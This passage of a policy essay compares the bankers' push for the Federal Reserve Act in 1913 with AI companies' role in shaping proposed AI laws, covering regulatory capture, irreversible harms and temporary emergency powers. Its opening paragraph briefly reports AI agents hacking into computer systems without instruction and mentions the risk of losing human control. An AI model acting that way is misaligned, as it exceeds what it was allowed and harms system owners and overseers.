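Bankers and politicians in 1913 had lived through repeated panics and could count the suspended payments, failed firms and lost jobs. AI has had serious incidents, including AI agents hacking into computer systems without instruction, but not the mass deaths or loss of human control that the proposed laws are meant to prevent. This makes capture harder to judge, because scholars can study whether the Federal Reserve made suspensions rarer, while people judging an AI law have to compare forecasts on which they disagree. Sacks said in September that fear of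 AI was "becoming a panic" (in an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Waiting for evidence as good as the bankers had would also be a mistake if the worst forecasts are right. Thomas points out that some of the possible harms are irreversible and that no company could pay for them afterwards. The country recovered from the panic of 1907 and could then argue about its causes, but it might not get that chance after an AI catastrophe.

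The bankers' remedy was also already in use abroad, so the National Monetary Commission could study working central banks in Europe and question people who had no stake in which American banks gained. No country has long experience of regulating advanced AI, and nobody has tested a compulsory 60- to 90-day wait between models. AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so Congress has fewer ways to check their advice than Aldrich had to check Warburg's.

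The bankers wanted a lender as well as a supervisor. A central bank could supply them with cash in a panic, so they had a reason to accept some supervision in return. AI companies aren't asking for a lender, but they may gain rules that bind their competitors, protection from antitrust suits, relief from state laws, or an end to sudden orders such as the one that stopped Anthropic's models in June.

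Some of these benefits are easier to remove from a bill than the bankers' benefits were. In 1913, Congress could not create an institution that rescued banks in a panic without giving banks a valuable service. But today it could require safety tests for AI without overriding any state law. If a company says it would oppose the tests unless the bill also overrode state laws, we learn something about its priorities. The company may still have an honest reason for its position, since a company that operates in fifty states has reason to want one set of rules.

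Regulators may also have less time with AI. Congress took six years to pass the Federal Reserve Act after the panic of 1907, and the Reserve Banks opened almost a year later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said this autumn that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year. If he is even roughly right, a six-year study would come too late.

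While Congress studied the banks, the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908 let them issue emergency notes, which proved useful in 1914. A temporary AI law could similarly give an agency limited emergency powers while Congress debates a permanent regulator. An expiry date would make it harder for any company to turn an early advantage into a lasting one.
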